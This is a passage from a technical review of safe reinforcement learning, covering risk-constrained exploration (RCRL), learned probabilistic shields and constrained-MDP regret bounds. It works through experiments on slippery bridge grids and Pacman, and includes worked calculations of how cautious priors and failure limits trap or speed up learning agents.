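As C(n) approaches zero, the rule compares only the expected risk with Φ_max. Mitta and colleagues conclude that the agent then never takes an action whose expected risk is above the limit, but safety mode can force it to take one. An expected risk below the limit is also only weak assurance that the true risk is below it. With a flat prior over falling and not falling, 100 safe tries bring the expected one-step risk down to 0.0098, so a limit of 0.01 would permit the action. But the agent's belief still gives a 36 per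 cent chance that the true risk is above 0.01.

The stated confidence is approximate. For a single step, Cantelli's inequality makes it too cautious. In the example of the untried action, the rule permits the action when the required confidence has dropped to about 0.38, but the agent actually assigns a probability of about 0.80 to the risk being below 0.33.

Approximating the mean and variance of the risk over several steps introduces further errors, which are largest when data are scarce. Suppose an action either causes a fall or leaves the robot where it was, and the robot plans to take it twice. With a flat prior, the method computes a mean risk of 0.75, while the exact mean is 0.67. After 98 tries without a fall, the two means differ by only 0.0001. The approximation is too cautious in this example, but it is not guaranteed to err in that direction in every case.

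### The slippery bridge

Mitta and colleagues tested RCRL on a grid of 400 squares in which the agent had to cross a narrow bridge past unsafe squares. Each move went in the intended direction 96 per cent of the time and in some other direction otherwise. The agent could read labels up to two moves away and used a horizon of two. An episode ended when the agent reached the goal, entered an unsafe square or had taken 400 steps. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and the shortest crossing took 22 steps.

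The agent started with one of three priors. The flat prior had one imaginary count for every possible outcome of a move. The weak prior had 12 for the intended outcome and one for each of the others, and the accurate prior had 96 and one. In the version with five actions (the four compass directions and "stay"), these priors put the chance of slipping in any particular wrong direction at 20, 6.25 and 1 per cent respectively, and the true figure was 1 per cent. A second version added the four diagonal moves.

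The figures below are averages over ten agents. Episodes that were neither crossings nor failures ran out of time.

| Prior | Φ_max | Episodes | Five actions: crossings | Five actions: failures | Nine actions: crossings | Nine actions: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 299.1 | 173.4 |
| Flat | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 348.9 | 523.2 |
| Weak | 0.33 | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 444.7 | 38.9 |
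| Weak | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 17.6 | 14.5 |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 391.7 | 15.4 |
| Accurate | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 430.0 | 2.2 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 | 367.9 | 1,119.2 |

With five actions, Q-learning failed in 66 per cent of its episodes, against 11 per cent for RCRL with a flat prior and a limit of 0.33. RCRL also learned faster. Every RCRL agent found a nearly optimal route within 150 to 300 episodes, except the one with the flat prior and a limit of 0.01. Q-learning hardly ever crossed the bridge in its first 500 episodes and settled on a good route in only about half the runs. Mitta and colleagues explain that Q-learning kept ending its episodes in unsafe squares before it could reach the bridge, while the RCRL agents survived long enough to explore.

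Q-learning may have been an easy baseline to beat, though. The results table lists it with a penalty, but the paper does not give the penalty's size, and in the task description entering an unsafe square earns 0, the same as any ordinary step. Without a penalty, a Q-learner that starts with all its values at zero learns nothing from entering an unsafe square until it has found the goal. Plain Q-learning also did badly on a bridge-crossing task in Goodall and Belardinelli's 2026 experiments, where it stayed safe with a probability of 0.37 and the requirement was 0.95.

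With the flat prior, the agent still had to learn from falls, because at first it could not tell a step into an unsafe square from a step away. With five possible outcomes, one fall raised the estimated chance of falling from 1/5 to at least 2/6, which was enough to put that action above the limit of 0.33 in the square where it was taken. But the agent kept separate counts for every square, so it could not apply what it learned in one square to another.

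### The agent that stayed where it was

Tightening the limit from 0.33 to 0.01 made the agent with the flat prior fail more often. With five actions, its failure rate rose from 11 to 28 per cent, and more than half the time it had not found a good route after 1,500 episodes.

Mitta and colleagues traced much of the trouble to safety mode. Suppose the agent stands two squares from an unsafe square. Under the flat prior, any action seems to have a 0.2 chance of taking it next to the unsafe square, and then a 0.2 chance of taking it into that square on the following step. The expected risk is 0.04 for every action, so none meets the limit of 0.01. All the actions tie in safety mode, and the agent picks one at random.

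If the agent picks "stay" and does stay, that outcome now has two counts out of six. The estimated chance of drifting towards danger falls to 1/6, and the expected risk to 0.033. "Stay" now has the lowest estimated risk, so safety mode allows no other action. Every further stay strengthens the preference. After five of them, even a slip towards the unsafe square would not raise the risk estimate enough to make another action look safer.

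In the run that Mitta and colleagues mapped, the agent visited one square far more than any other because it had chosen "stay" on its first visit. It could leave only by slipping, which happened once in 25 steps on average. It learned nothing about the other actions from slipping, and when it came back it chose "stay" again.

Lowering the required confidence cannot free this agent, because even with no allowance for uncertainty the expected risk of the untried actions is 0.04, which is above its limit. With a limit of 0.33, the agent is not trapped at this distance. The bound on an untried action is about 0.18 even at 90 per cent confidence, so every action is permitted.

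The trap may also explain the extra failures. An agent that settles on "stay" beside an unsafe square will eventually slip to another square, and with five actions, one slip in four goes into the unsafe one. It would risk failure at every step without getting closer to the goal.

Mitta and colleagues treat this behaviour as a fault that arises only when a flat prior is combined with a very strict limit. The agent may also never test a useful action because its initial belief puts the risk above the limit. They argue that this second effect is intended, since safety during learning requires accepting that the agent may not explore everything.

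A flat prior may have had a similar effect in a later experiment. One estimator that Brorholt and colleagues tested in 2026 produces a single best guess of each probability, smoothed by nine imaginary observations of every possible outcome. In their world with a stationary predator, the agent using this estimator almost never left the area around its starting point during 10,000 episodes, while agents using intervals found the goal. They do not attribute the failure to the prior, but it is a plausible cause, because the smoothing makes a slip towards the predator look as likely as the intended move until the agent has enough data to correct the estimate.

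### Why the accurate prior failed more often

At a limit of 0.01 with five actions, agents with the accurate prior failed an average of 14.4 times in 500 episodes, and agents with the weak prior 0.5 times. Across ten agents of each kind, that is 144 failures against five, a difference too large to be due to chance.

The weak prior overstates the danger of slipping. From two squares away, a step towards an unsafe square has an expected 12/16 chance of ending next to it, and the retreat that follows has an expected 1/16 chance of slipping in. The product is 0.047, far above the limit. Under the accurate prior, the same calculation gives 0.96 × 0.01, or 0.0096, just below the limit. The rule therefore lets the agent with the accurate prior stand next to an unsafe square, where every step has an actual 1 per cent chance of slipping in.

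The maps of visited squares fit this account. The agent with the accurate prior regularly passed through a square beside an unsafe one, while the agent with the weak prior took one more step to the side before turning. If the latter had stepped next to an unsafe square at least once in each of its 385 crossings, it would have failed about four times, so it must almost always have avoided squares next to unsafe ones.

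Mitta and colleagues attribute the difference to the two expected risks, but the falling confidence must have played a part too. At 90 per cent confidence, the accurate prior gives a bound of about 0.038 on the risk of that step towards danger. To bring the bound below 0.01, the agent would have to retreat from the adjacent square almost 300 times without slipping into the unsafe one. A step with an expected risk of 0.0096 can be permitted only when C(n) is close to zero.

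The agent with the accurate prior took risks of up to 1 per cent per action, as its rule allowed. When Mitta and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.33 per cent, it kept its distance as well, failed 1.1 times in 500 episodes and learned faster than any other agent. The weak prior had, in effect, tightened the limit by exaggerating the risk.

Such an exaggeration can last because the agent avoids the squares next to danger, reaches them mostly by slipping, and so collects few data there. To correct it, the agent would have to retreat safely from each of these squares about 59 times before a limit of 0.01 would let it go there on purpose. On this grid, avoiding them kept the agent safe without hurting its performance much, because there was a good route around them.

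### Nine actions instead of five

The weak prior was much less successful in the version with diagonal moves. With the limit still at 0.01, crossings fell from 384.6 to 17.6, failures rose from 0.5 to 14.5, and the agent ran out of time in about 468 of 500 episodes. Raising the limit to 0.33 increased crossings to 444.7 and failures to 38.9.

Mitta and colleagues suggest that a limit of 0.01 may have been too low. A calculation shows how this could be true for nine actions even though the limit had worked for five. Suppose the unsafe squares form a straight row, and the agent walks parallel to it with one row of safe squares in between. With five actions, the weak prior gives a 1/16 chance of slipping towards the row and then a 1/16 chance of slipping into it, an expected risk of 0.0039. The agent may walk there once the required confidence has fallen to about 0.58, so in this case the schedule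 opens a safe path, as its designers intended.

With nine actions, three wrong directions lead towards the row instead of one, and the imaginary counts add up to 20. The estimated chance of a harmful slip is 3/20 at each step, and the expected risk is 0.0225. No action can pass at any level of confidence, so the agent enters safety mode, where it can get stuck as before. The true risk is 0.000225, a hundredth of the estimate.

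So the same imaginary counts and limit gave a workable agent in one version of the grid and a nearly useless one in the other. A designer has to choose the prior and the limit together, and check them again whenever the set of actions changes. That is hard to do in advance, because RCRL is used when the transition probabilities are unknown.

The accurate prior was much less sensitive. With nine actions and a limit of 0.0033, it gave 430.0 crossings and 2.2 failures, even though its imaginary counts now implied a 7.7 per cent chance of slipping instead of the true 4. This moderate error in a strong prior was harmless here, but it was on the cautious side, and Mitta and colleagues did not test a prior that makes the environment look safer than it is.

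### Pacman and later work

The other test was the Pacman maze in which Mitta and colleagues compared horizons of two and three steps. The maze had about 4,000 states, two pieces of food and one ghost, which moved towards the agent 90 per cent of the time. The agent had a flat prior and a limit of 0.33. RCRL failed in about a quarter of its episodes at either horizon, while Q-learning with a penalty failed in all 1,500. The gap is large, but each result comes from a single agent. Like the bridge results, these date from 2024 and concern a small simulated world in which a failure only means restarting.

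*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) reused the bridge for a method that assumes the transition probabilities are known. The agent had four actions, with no option to stay, and had to keep the failure probability of a whole run below 0.01. It stayed below that limit throughout training and learned to cross. It learned much more slowly than an unshielded agent because the most direct path led through the unsafe squares and it had to find the way round.

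A limit of 0.01 on the whole run allows an average of five failures in 500 episodes. In the five-action version, RCRL with the weak prior stayed below five failures at this limit, without being given the transition probabilities. The accurate prior in effect supplied them, but with it RCRL had nearly three times as many failures as the 0.01 limit allows, and stayed below five only at the stricter limit of 0.0033. The comparison is rough because the rules of movement differed and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did not run RCRL themselves.

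Later work provides some theory for relaxing caution on a schedule, though for reward instead of failures. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) also gives the agent a Dirichlet belief about every action. When the agent estimates the future reward from an action, it uses a chosen quantile of that belief instead of the mean. A low quantile makes the estimate pessimistic and a high one makes it optimistic. The gap between the resulting value and the true one shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations.

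Their schedule starts with low quantiles and raises them over time, especially for actions that the agent has rarely tried. It therefore depends on the stage of learning and on how often the agent has tried each action, whereas RCRL's schedule depends only on visits to the state. RCRL also stops at the mean, while their schedule continues past it to optimistic estimates.

Song and colleagues prove that the total reward lost while learning, averaged over the prior, grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step approaches zero. Mitta and colleagues have no comparable result for their schedule. However, Song and colleagues' proof does not limit how often an agent enters an unsafe state, and they distinguish their aim from safe exploration. The risk they study comes from having too little data and disappears as the agent collects more, but learning about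 a slippery bridge does not make it less slippery.

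## How caution slows or stops learning

The agent that chose "stay" forever had a flat prior and a very strict limit. A similar trap threatens any agent that needs evidence before it may act. Three premises lead to it:

1. The agent may take an action only if the upper bound on its failure probability is below the critical probability.
2. Before the first try, that bound is close to 1.
3. The bound falls only if the agent tries the action.

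If all three hold, the agent never tries the action, even if it is safe. Brorholt and colleagues describe this problem in shields that learn their model from the agent's experience. Such a shield cannot distinguish an action shown to be risky from one it has too little data to judge, so it blocks both.

Taken literally, the premises would also rule out the agent's first step, since every action is untried at the start. The fallback rule prevents this by letting the agent act, and so begin to collect data, when the permitted-action set is empty. But the rule stops applying once any action is permitted, and the agent can then no longer try actions outside the set. Suppose the robot in the middle of the walkway can also stand still, and has done so often enough to bring the upper bound on that action's probability of failure below 0.10. Standing still is now permitted, so the robot never takes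 the outer step. Which actions end up permitted depends partly on which ones the robot happened to try first.

The second premise is not always true over several steps. If the agent knows which states an action can lead to, and danger can't be reached from any of them before the horizon, the bound is zero even if the agent has never tried the action. The trap therefore matters mainly near danger, but with a horizon of 100 steps, that includes most of a small world.

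### How many tries it takes

An agent that is allowed to try an action still needs many tries to lower the bound. The table shows how many it needs at 95 per cent confidence if it never observes a failure.

| Critical probability | Clopper-Pearson bound | Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 8 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

With Clopper-Pearson at 95 per cent confidence, the number of failure-free tries needed is roughly three divided by the limit, so a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many. Raising the confidence adds far fewer tries. At a limit of 0.01, going from 95 to 99 per cent raises the number only from 299 to 459.

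The tries are themselves dangerous. The agent should expect about three failures in 299 tries of an action whose true risk is 0.01, or in 2,995 tries of one whose true risk is 0.001.

An acceptable action can also fail the test. An action with a true risk of 0.005, half the limit of 0.01, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 tries without a failure. After one failure, the agent needs 473 tries in total. The test is quick only for actions much safer than the limit. An action with a true risk of 0.001, for example, has a 74 per cent chance of no failures in 299 tries.

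In the bridge experiments of Mitta and colleagues, agents could not have established from experience alone that every action in every square met a failure limit of 0.01. Most agents had 500 episodes of at most 400 steps, or at most 200,000 steps in all. At 299 tries each, that is enough for only 668 of the grid's 2,000 combinations of square and action, and an agent trying to reach a goal does not spread its tries evenly.

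### Four ways out

With an informative prior, the bound can start low enough to permit an action the agent has never tried. To get a 95 per cent upper bound below 0.01 before the first try, the designer must supply a prior equivalent to 299 safe tries and one fall. That is as much evidence as the agent would otherwise have had to collect. If the designer is wrong, the rule permits the agent's first real tries on the basis of false evidence.

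*Cautious Bayesian MPC* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2020) describes a controller that starts with a prior distribution, perhaps derived from production tolerances, over models of the system. At the start of each episode, the controller draws one model at random from its current beliefs and plans as if that model were correct, while keeping a margin from the safety limits. The paper proves that the expected number of unsafe episodes grows more slowly than the total number of episodes, so the share that are unsafe tends to zero. Accidents can still happen, especially early on. The bound is an average over the prior, so it guarantees little for a machine that the prior treats as very unlikely. The proof also assumes that the controller would keep its margin, in expectation, if it knew the true model.

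Earlier data or a simulator removes the third premise, since the bound can fall before the agent has tried anything. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took this route with a simulator. Without one, someone has to collect the data on the real machine. Brorholt and colleagues object that if an ordinary learning agent does this, nothing protects it while it does. The method works best where a cautious human has already operated the machine for years. (The third premise also fails if the agent can learn about one state from similar ones, as in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*.)

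An agent with a known safe policy can follow it while learning and return to it when needed. Wendl and colleagues tested this on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Their algorithm, SOOPER, started from a cautious policy trained in a simulator. Over five training runs on the real car, it stayed within its safety limit throughout and ended with roughly twice the reward of the starting policy. This is one of the few results on real hardware, although SOOPER predicts the car's motion with neural networks instead of counting visits.

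An agent with a safe policy can still get stuck. The best policy may at first lie outside the set that the agent can certify as safe, and searching for reward inside that set may not enlarge it. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus for visiting states where its model is uncertain, even if it expects little reward there.

The fourth solution is to let the agent break the rule on a small share of steps by taking an action that does not meet the limit. This removes the first premise, and it is the solution Brorholt and colleagues chose.

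### A shield that learns along with the agent

The agent learns by Q-learning, and each update of the shield uses the agent's own transition counts. On 5 per cent of steps, the agent ignores the shield and picks any action at random. The horizon tests described earlier were part of a larger study of 21 settings in the same five simulated worlds.

The learned shield's benefit is clearest in gravity, the world with the gravity well. Without a shield, the final policy entered an unsafe state in 99.2 per cent of episodes, even though training penalised the agent for this. With the learned shield, this fell to about 4 per cent, but the reward also fell, from 30.35 to 8.27. In most of the worlds, the learned shield allowed about as many violations during training as a shield that used the true probabilities.

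In "antlion", the world with a stationary predator between the start and the goal, a map of the agents' movements shows that those with interval-based shields reached the goal along a few narrow paths. The unshielded agent and the one whose shield knew the true probabilities moved more freely around their routes. Each trip along a path narrows the intervals there, while the squares on either side keep wide intervals and stay blocked.

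The default intervals make this worse. If an interval starts as 0 to 1 with a strength of ten imaginary tries, an action that can cause failure in one step needs 190 safe tries to meet the limit of 0.05, compared with 59 using Clopper-Pearson.

An optimistic shield uses the lower end of the same interval as its risk estimate. That estimate is zero until the first failure, so the shield never blocks an action that has not yet failed, whereas the pessimistic shield permits an action only after a long record without accidents. If the first failure comes on try n, the optimistic estimate rises to 1/(10 + n), which is high enough to block the action only if n is nine or less.

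In the aircraft encounter, optimism was not the more dangerous choice, because the pessimistic shield held the agent to its first familiar route. The resulting policies earned slightly more reward than policies trained under the true probabilities because they took slightly more risk.

The time between updates of the shield also mattered. The figures below are for the pessimistic shield.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft: unsafe episodes | Antlion: reward | Antlion: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
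|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | −10.74 | 9.7% | −2.32 | 0.0% |
| 500 | 10.5% | −10.46 | 11.0% | 2.95 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 5.27 | 4.5% | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| 1,500 | 7.8% | 6.17 | 3.7% | 11.02 | 3.5% |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 6.06 | 4.0% | 12.92 | 8.2% |

Updating the shield more often made the agent less safe in the aircraft world, and in the other two worlds the agent received less reward. A likely reason is that the first update commits the agent to what it has seen so far. Until then, the fallback rule probably permits most actions, because they all look about equally unsafe. The agent therefore explores almost freely before the first update, and a shield built after 250 episodes has fewer routes to approve than one built after 2,000. This does not explain the results in the world with sinkholes, where the reward was 84.78 with updates every 500 episodes and 57.05 with updates every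 1,000. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single delay between updates is best.

If this account is right, the shield also gives little protection in the first block of episodes, when the agent has learned the least.

### What random trials do to the safety claim

Brorholt and colleagues also ran a version in which the random steps could use only permitted actions. Once the shield had found one acceptable route, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new. This did no harm in some worlds, where the first route was good enough, but in antlion and gravity it kept the agent from finding more promising routes. The trap therefore occurs in practice, and trying actions outside the permitted set helps the agent escape it.

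Random steps also remove the guarantee during training. At a rate of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one random step is 64 per cent in an aircraft encounter of 20 steps and 99.4 per cent in an episode of 100 steps. Some random steps will happen to use permitted actions, but nothing ensures this. Suppose the designer wants random steps to add at most 5 percentage points to the failure probability of a 100-step episode, and knows nothing about what the untried actions do. Each random step could be fatal, so only about one step in 2,000 could be random, which is a hundredth of the rate Brorholt and colleagues used.

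The failure rates in Brorholt and colleagues' tables describe the final policies, which no longer try random actions. During training, they aim only for few violations and accept that some may be unavoidable. The "limit 0.05" therefore does not apply to what happened while the agent was learning.

One suggestion is that a future version might start with an optimistic shield and become stricter later. RCRL does the reverse, starting strict and relaxing with each visit. Starting loose makes sense if early accidents do little damage, but it is the wrong order if one could destroy the machine.

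### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

The theory of constrained learning accounts for how much risk the agent may take, which a fixed rate of random trials does not. The agent learns over K episodes of H steps each, and a policy is safe if its expected cost per episode is at most a threshold. As before, this expected cost equals the failure probability if each episode ends at its first failure and the only cost is 1 for that failure. The threshold applies to the whole episode, not to each action.

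Theoretical analyses measure the effect of caution by regret, the total reward that the agent loses over all episodes compared with the best safe policy. In the results below, regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, K, so with 100 times as many episodes the average loss per episode falls to a tenth.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced an algorithm called OptPess-LP. It needs a policy known to be strictly safe, meaning its expected cost is below the threshold by some margin d. The agent adds a bonus to the estimated reward of actions it has rarely tried, and a penalty to their estimated cost. It then picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost stays within the threshold.

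At the start, the penalties are so large that even the safe policy would fail this test. The agent therefore follows the safe policy until that policy's pessimistic cost has fallen to halfway between its true cost and the threshold. After that, the agent can use policies that include untried actions, because an action's penalty counts only in proportion to how often the policy takes it. A policy can pass if it rarely takes the unknown action and otherwise behaves like the safe one. The first premise of the trap no longer holds, because the limit applies to a policy's average behaviour instead of to each action.

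Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse an algorithm called S-OPS that makes the arithmetic explicit. Before each episode, the agent decides at random whether to run the safe policy or an exploratory one. It explores with probability

(α − β) / (w − β)

where α is the threshold, β is the expected cost of the safe policy and w is a pessimistic bound on the cost of the exploratory one, here assumed to be above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a failure probability of 0.05, the safe policy has 0.01, and the exploratory policy might be certain to fail, so w is 1. The agent may explore in about one episode in 25. If the safe policy's risk is 0.03, it may explore in about one in 49, and at 0.05 it may not explore at all.

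These algorithms satisfy the constraint "in every episode", but under this rule the constraint applies to the probability of failure before the agent randomly chooses whether to explore. Once it has chosen to explore, the episode may fail with any probability up to w. This way of counting risk is sensible for a large fleet of cheap drones, but it might not suit the owner of a single expensive machine.

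### What the guarantees cost

Later work reduced the regret bound. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) also makes the agent optimistic about the transition probabilities, which removes a factor of √S from the bound, where S is the number of states. With 400 states, that is a factor of 20. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents DOPE+, which uses a tighter cost penalty and removes a further factor of √H.

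Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, extended the approach to environments too large to list state by state, provided a fixed number of features describes their rewards, costs and transitions. Their agent falls back on the safe policy only while it is unsure of that policy's cost. For the simplest case, with one decision per episode, they prove that the number of episodes spent on the safe policy grows only with the logarithm of K, the total number of episodes.

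The table leaves out logarithms and terms that do not grow with K. A is the number of actions.

| Source | Algorithm | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | OptPess-LP | (H³/d) · √(S³AK) |
| Bura and colleagues | DOPE | (H³/d) · S · √(AK) |
| *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | DOPE+ | (H^2.5/d) · S · √(AK) |
| Kitamura and colleagues | OPSE-LCMDP | (H⁴/d) · √(m⁵K) |
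| Zuo and Stradi | MA-OPS | (H³/ρ) · S · √(AK) |

In the first four rows, halving the safe policy's margin doubles the bound. MA-OPS replaces d with ρ, the largest margin that any policy could achieve, which may be much larger than d. It uses the mixing rule to search for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, then starts from that policy instead. It also allows the rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next.

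The search takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/(dρ), and Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can avoid this dependence. Suppose an agent has two attractive untried actions, one safe and one unsafe, and doesn't know which is which. A policy that would be safe either way can use them with a total probability of only about d/ρ. The actions differ in cost by an amount of order ρ, so each try yields information of order ρ², and each episode yields about dρ. If ρ is 0.1 and d is 0.01, the agent must stay close to its starting policy for about 1,000 episodes. If d is 0.001, it must do so for about 10,000, and the number grows without limit as d approaches zero.

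Bounds like these describe the worst case and can be far from practical. DOPE follows the safe policy for an opening phase whose length is proportional to S²AH⁴/d². One test problem from Bura and colleagues is a media player with a buffer of up to 20 packets, two service speeds and ten steps per episode. It has 21 states and a margin of 4, so the formula gives an opening phase of about 550,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

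In simulations, DOPE's opening phase was short compared with OptPess-LP's. OptPess-LP used its safe policy for long stretches and kept losing reward at a constant rate. Starting from a less conservative safe policy helped DOPE only a little. The results are averages over 20 runs on small problems, so they are better evidence of how the algorithms rank than of how long a real machine would take.

The guarantee is weaker without a known safe policy. Liu and colleagues give a second algorithm for an agent that knows only that a safe policy exists and what its constraint value is. The agent's total violation stays below a constant, however many episodes it runs. But very safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in this total, which is reasonable for an energy budget but makes little sense for crashes.

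*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that an agent needs more episodes to learn when its final policy must strictly satisfy the constraint. To find a policy within ε of the best, an agent that may exceed the threshold by ε needs a number of episodes proportional to SAH³/ε², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. This is the same as with no constraint. If the policy it returns must not exceed the threshold, the number is proportional to SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ measures how much room the constraint leaves. With ten steps per episode and ζ at 0.5, the second expression is 400 times the first. Even the strict version guarantees zero violation only for the policy that the agent returns at the end, not for those it tries while learning.

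### When caution speeds learning

However, cautious agents learned faster than unrestricted ones in the grid experiments by Mitta and colleagues and in those by Hasanbeig and colleagues.

As a rough example, suppose the goal is 22 steps away and gives the only reward. A careless agent with a 10 per cent chance of failure at each step reaches the goal in about 10 per cent of episodes. A cautious agent that takes a safer 44-step route, with a 1 per cent chance of failure at each step, reaches it in 64 per cent.

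Each time the agent reaches the goal, Q-learning passes the goal's value back by one step, so that value takes at least 22 arrivals to reach the start on the short route and 44 on the long one. This takes the careless agent about 220 episodes and the cautious agent about 70. The cautious agent learns faster, even though its route is twice as long, because it survives to reach the goal more often.

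This advantage depends on failure cutting the episode short. In Bura and colleagues' media player task, the constraint limited how often the agent used the faster service. An agent that exceeded the limit kept learning, and the algorithm that ignored safety during exploration learned fastest. The advantage also requires a permitted route to the reward. If every route includes actions that the agent is not allowed to try, it learns nothing about what lies beyond them, however long it survives.

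Caution can also help by simplifying the agent's problem. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, point out that banning unsafe actions may remove some of the randomness in the rewards. If a risky shortcut sometimes gives a high reward and sometimes a low one, an agent that is not allowed to take it has less noise to average out. The regret of their algorithm depends on how much the total reward varies under safe policies. If it does not vary, regret grows only with powers of the logarithm of K. However, their agent starts without a known safe policy and has to discover which actions are unsafe partly by taking them.

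## Limiting the risk of each action and of the whole run

The critical probability limits the risk of each action separately. If each action has a 1 per cent chance of immediate failure, a limit slightly above 1 per cent permits them all. Over 100 steps, the agent's chance of failing is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent would require an average immediate risk of about 0.05 per cent per step.

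If the risk of each action is calculated assuming the safest continuation, a longer horizon does not limit the risk of the whole run. The calculation assumes that the agent takes one risk and then behaves as safely as it can, but at the next step the agent may take another risk on the same assumption. Assuming the worst continuation does limit the risk of the whole run if the horizon covers the rest of it, but this forbids many harmless actions.

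### Risk already taken

In an example by Heck and colleagues, an agent faces three hazards, each with a 10 per cent chance of causing failure, and can avoid only the first two. Suppose the whole run may fail with a probability of at most 0.2. If the agent takes one of the avoidable hazards, its total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19, which is acceptable. If it takes both, the total is 0.271, which is too high, so whether it may take the second hazard depends on whether it took the first.

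Whether the agent may take the second hazard therefore depends on whether it took the first. But the agent is in the same state either way, and a memoryless rule uses only the current state, so its result is the same in both cases. With a limit of 0.2 on each action and the safest continuation, the rule permits both hazards.

The risk limit of 0.2 applies to the whole run as seen from its start, so runs that ended at the first hazard count towards it. Past risk therefore matters, even though an agent that has survived the first hazard faces the same future as one that avoided it.

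Permitted actions can also lead an agent to a state where no action is permitted. Suppose the limit is 0.10, and an action leads with equal probability to a safe state or to one where even the safest action has a risk of 0.18. The action's own risk is 0.09, so the agent may take it, and half the time it will then have no permitted action. The calculated risk of 0.09 is still correct if the fallback rule then picks the safest action. But if the danger lies beyond the horizon, the calculated risk will be too low.

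### Step limits that add up to the total

In RECREG, the algorithm of Goodall and Belardinelli, every step has its own limit, and the limits add up to no more than the failure probability ε allowed for the run. Besides its backup policy, the agent has a task policy, which it trains for reward. At step t the task policy proposes an action a, and the agent takes it if

Pr(ever unsafe, after taking a and then following the backup policy) < ε_t

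If the upper bound on an action's probability of failure exceeds the limit for that step, the backup policy chooses the action instead. To make the limits add up to ε over a run of T steps, the designer can set each one to ε/T. If the run has no fixed end, the limits must shrink to keep their sum at ε, as they do with ε_t = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²). With ε at 0.05, these limits are 0.03 at the first step, 0.0003 at the tenth and 0.000003 at the hundredth, so the agent is allowed almost no risk later in the run.

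Checking each task-policy action also limits the risk of the whole run. The steps where the agent follows the task policy divide the run into stretches. After the first step of a stretch, the agent follows the backup policy until the next stretch begins. The check at that first step puts the chance of failure during the stretch below ε_t, and the total risk over all stretches is at most ε.

The proof leaves out the risk of failure before the first permitted action. The theorem requires only that the backup policy's risk from every starting state be below ε, and does not add that risk to the risk of later steps. Suppose ε is 0.05 and a run has 100 steps with a limit of 0.0005 each. Every action at the start has a 0.04 chance of immediate failure, and an agent that survives the first step reaches safe ground. Because 0.04 exceeds the step limit, the backup policy has to take the first step.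 The task policy may then add almost 0.0005 at each of the other 99 steps, for a total risk of about 0.086. To correct this, the step limits should add up to ε minus the backup policy's risk at the start, or 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01 in this example. The correction makes little difference if the agent starts somewhere safe.

Equal limits are also wasteful, as Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge. Any part of the total risk that the agent does not use at one step is lost, which makes the rule very strict. One of their tasks is a slippery grid with a bridge, much like that of Mitta and colleagues, with 400 steps per run and an ε of 0.05, so each step would get a limit of 0.000125. If the agent walks parallel to a long row of unsafe squares, with one row of safe squares in between, a single step followed by a retreat has a risk of about 0.0002, so the rule forbids it. Yet if the agent stepped back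 after every slip, walking 22 steps along that row would have a total risk of only about 0.002.

The alternative they describe is a running allowance that starts at the full ε. After each step, the agent subtracts the immediate risk it took and divides the remainder by the probability of surviving that step. An immediate risk of 0.01 would turn an allowance of 0.05 into 0.04/0.99, or about 0.0404.

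This permits more, but the successive limits no longer add up to ε, so the theorem does not cover them. Suppose an action has no immediate risk and leads with equal probability to state B, where a risk of 0.08 is unavoidable, or to state C, which is safe. The action's risk is 0.04, so an allowance of 0.05 permits it. If the allowance stays at 0.05, an agent that reaches C may take a further risk of almost 0.05. The total risk is then almost 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.065, which exceeds the allowance. To prevent this, the allowance in C has to be reduced to account for the risk the agent would have faced in B.

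### What the three modes of RECREG guarantee

In the exact mode, the designer supplies the transition probabilities. The agent computes the backup policy and its risks before training, and the guarantee applies from the first training step (with the correction for a risky start).

In the model-based mode, the agent estimates the probabilities from visit counts. The guarantee begins only when the agent has tried every action in every state often enough to bring the error in its estimates within ε′/H*, where ε′ is smaller than the step limit and H* is a horizon long enough to reveal any action that exceeds that limit. For the bridge grid, with equal step limits and an H* of 4, the formula in the proof requires about 600 billion tries of each action in each square. If the agent knew that it could move only to neighbouring squares, about 30 billion would be enough. The theorem does not cover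 accidents while the agent collects these data.

The model-free mode learns the failure probability over H* steps directly, using updates similar to those of Q-learning. Its guarantee holds only in the limit where the agent has tried everything infinitely often.

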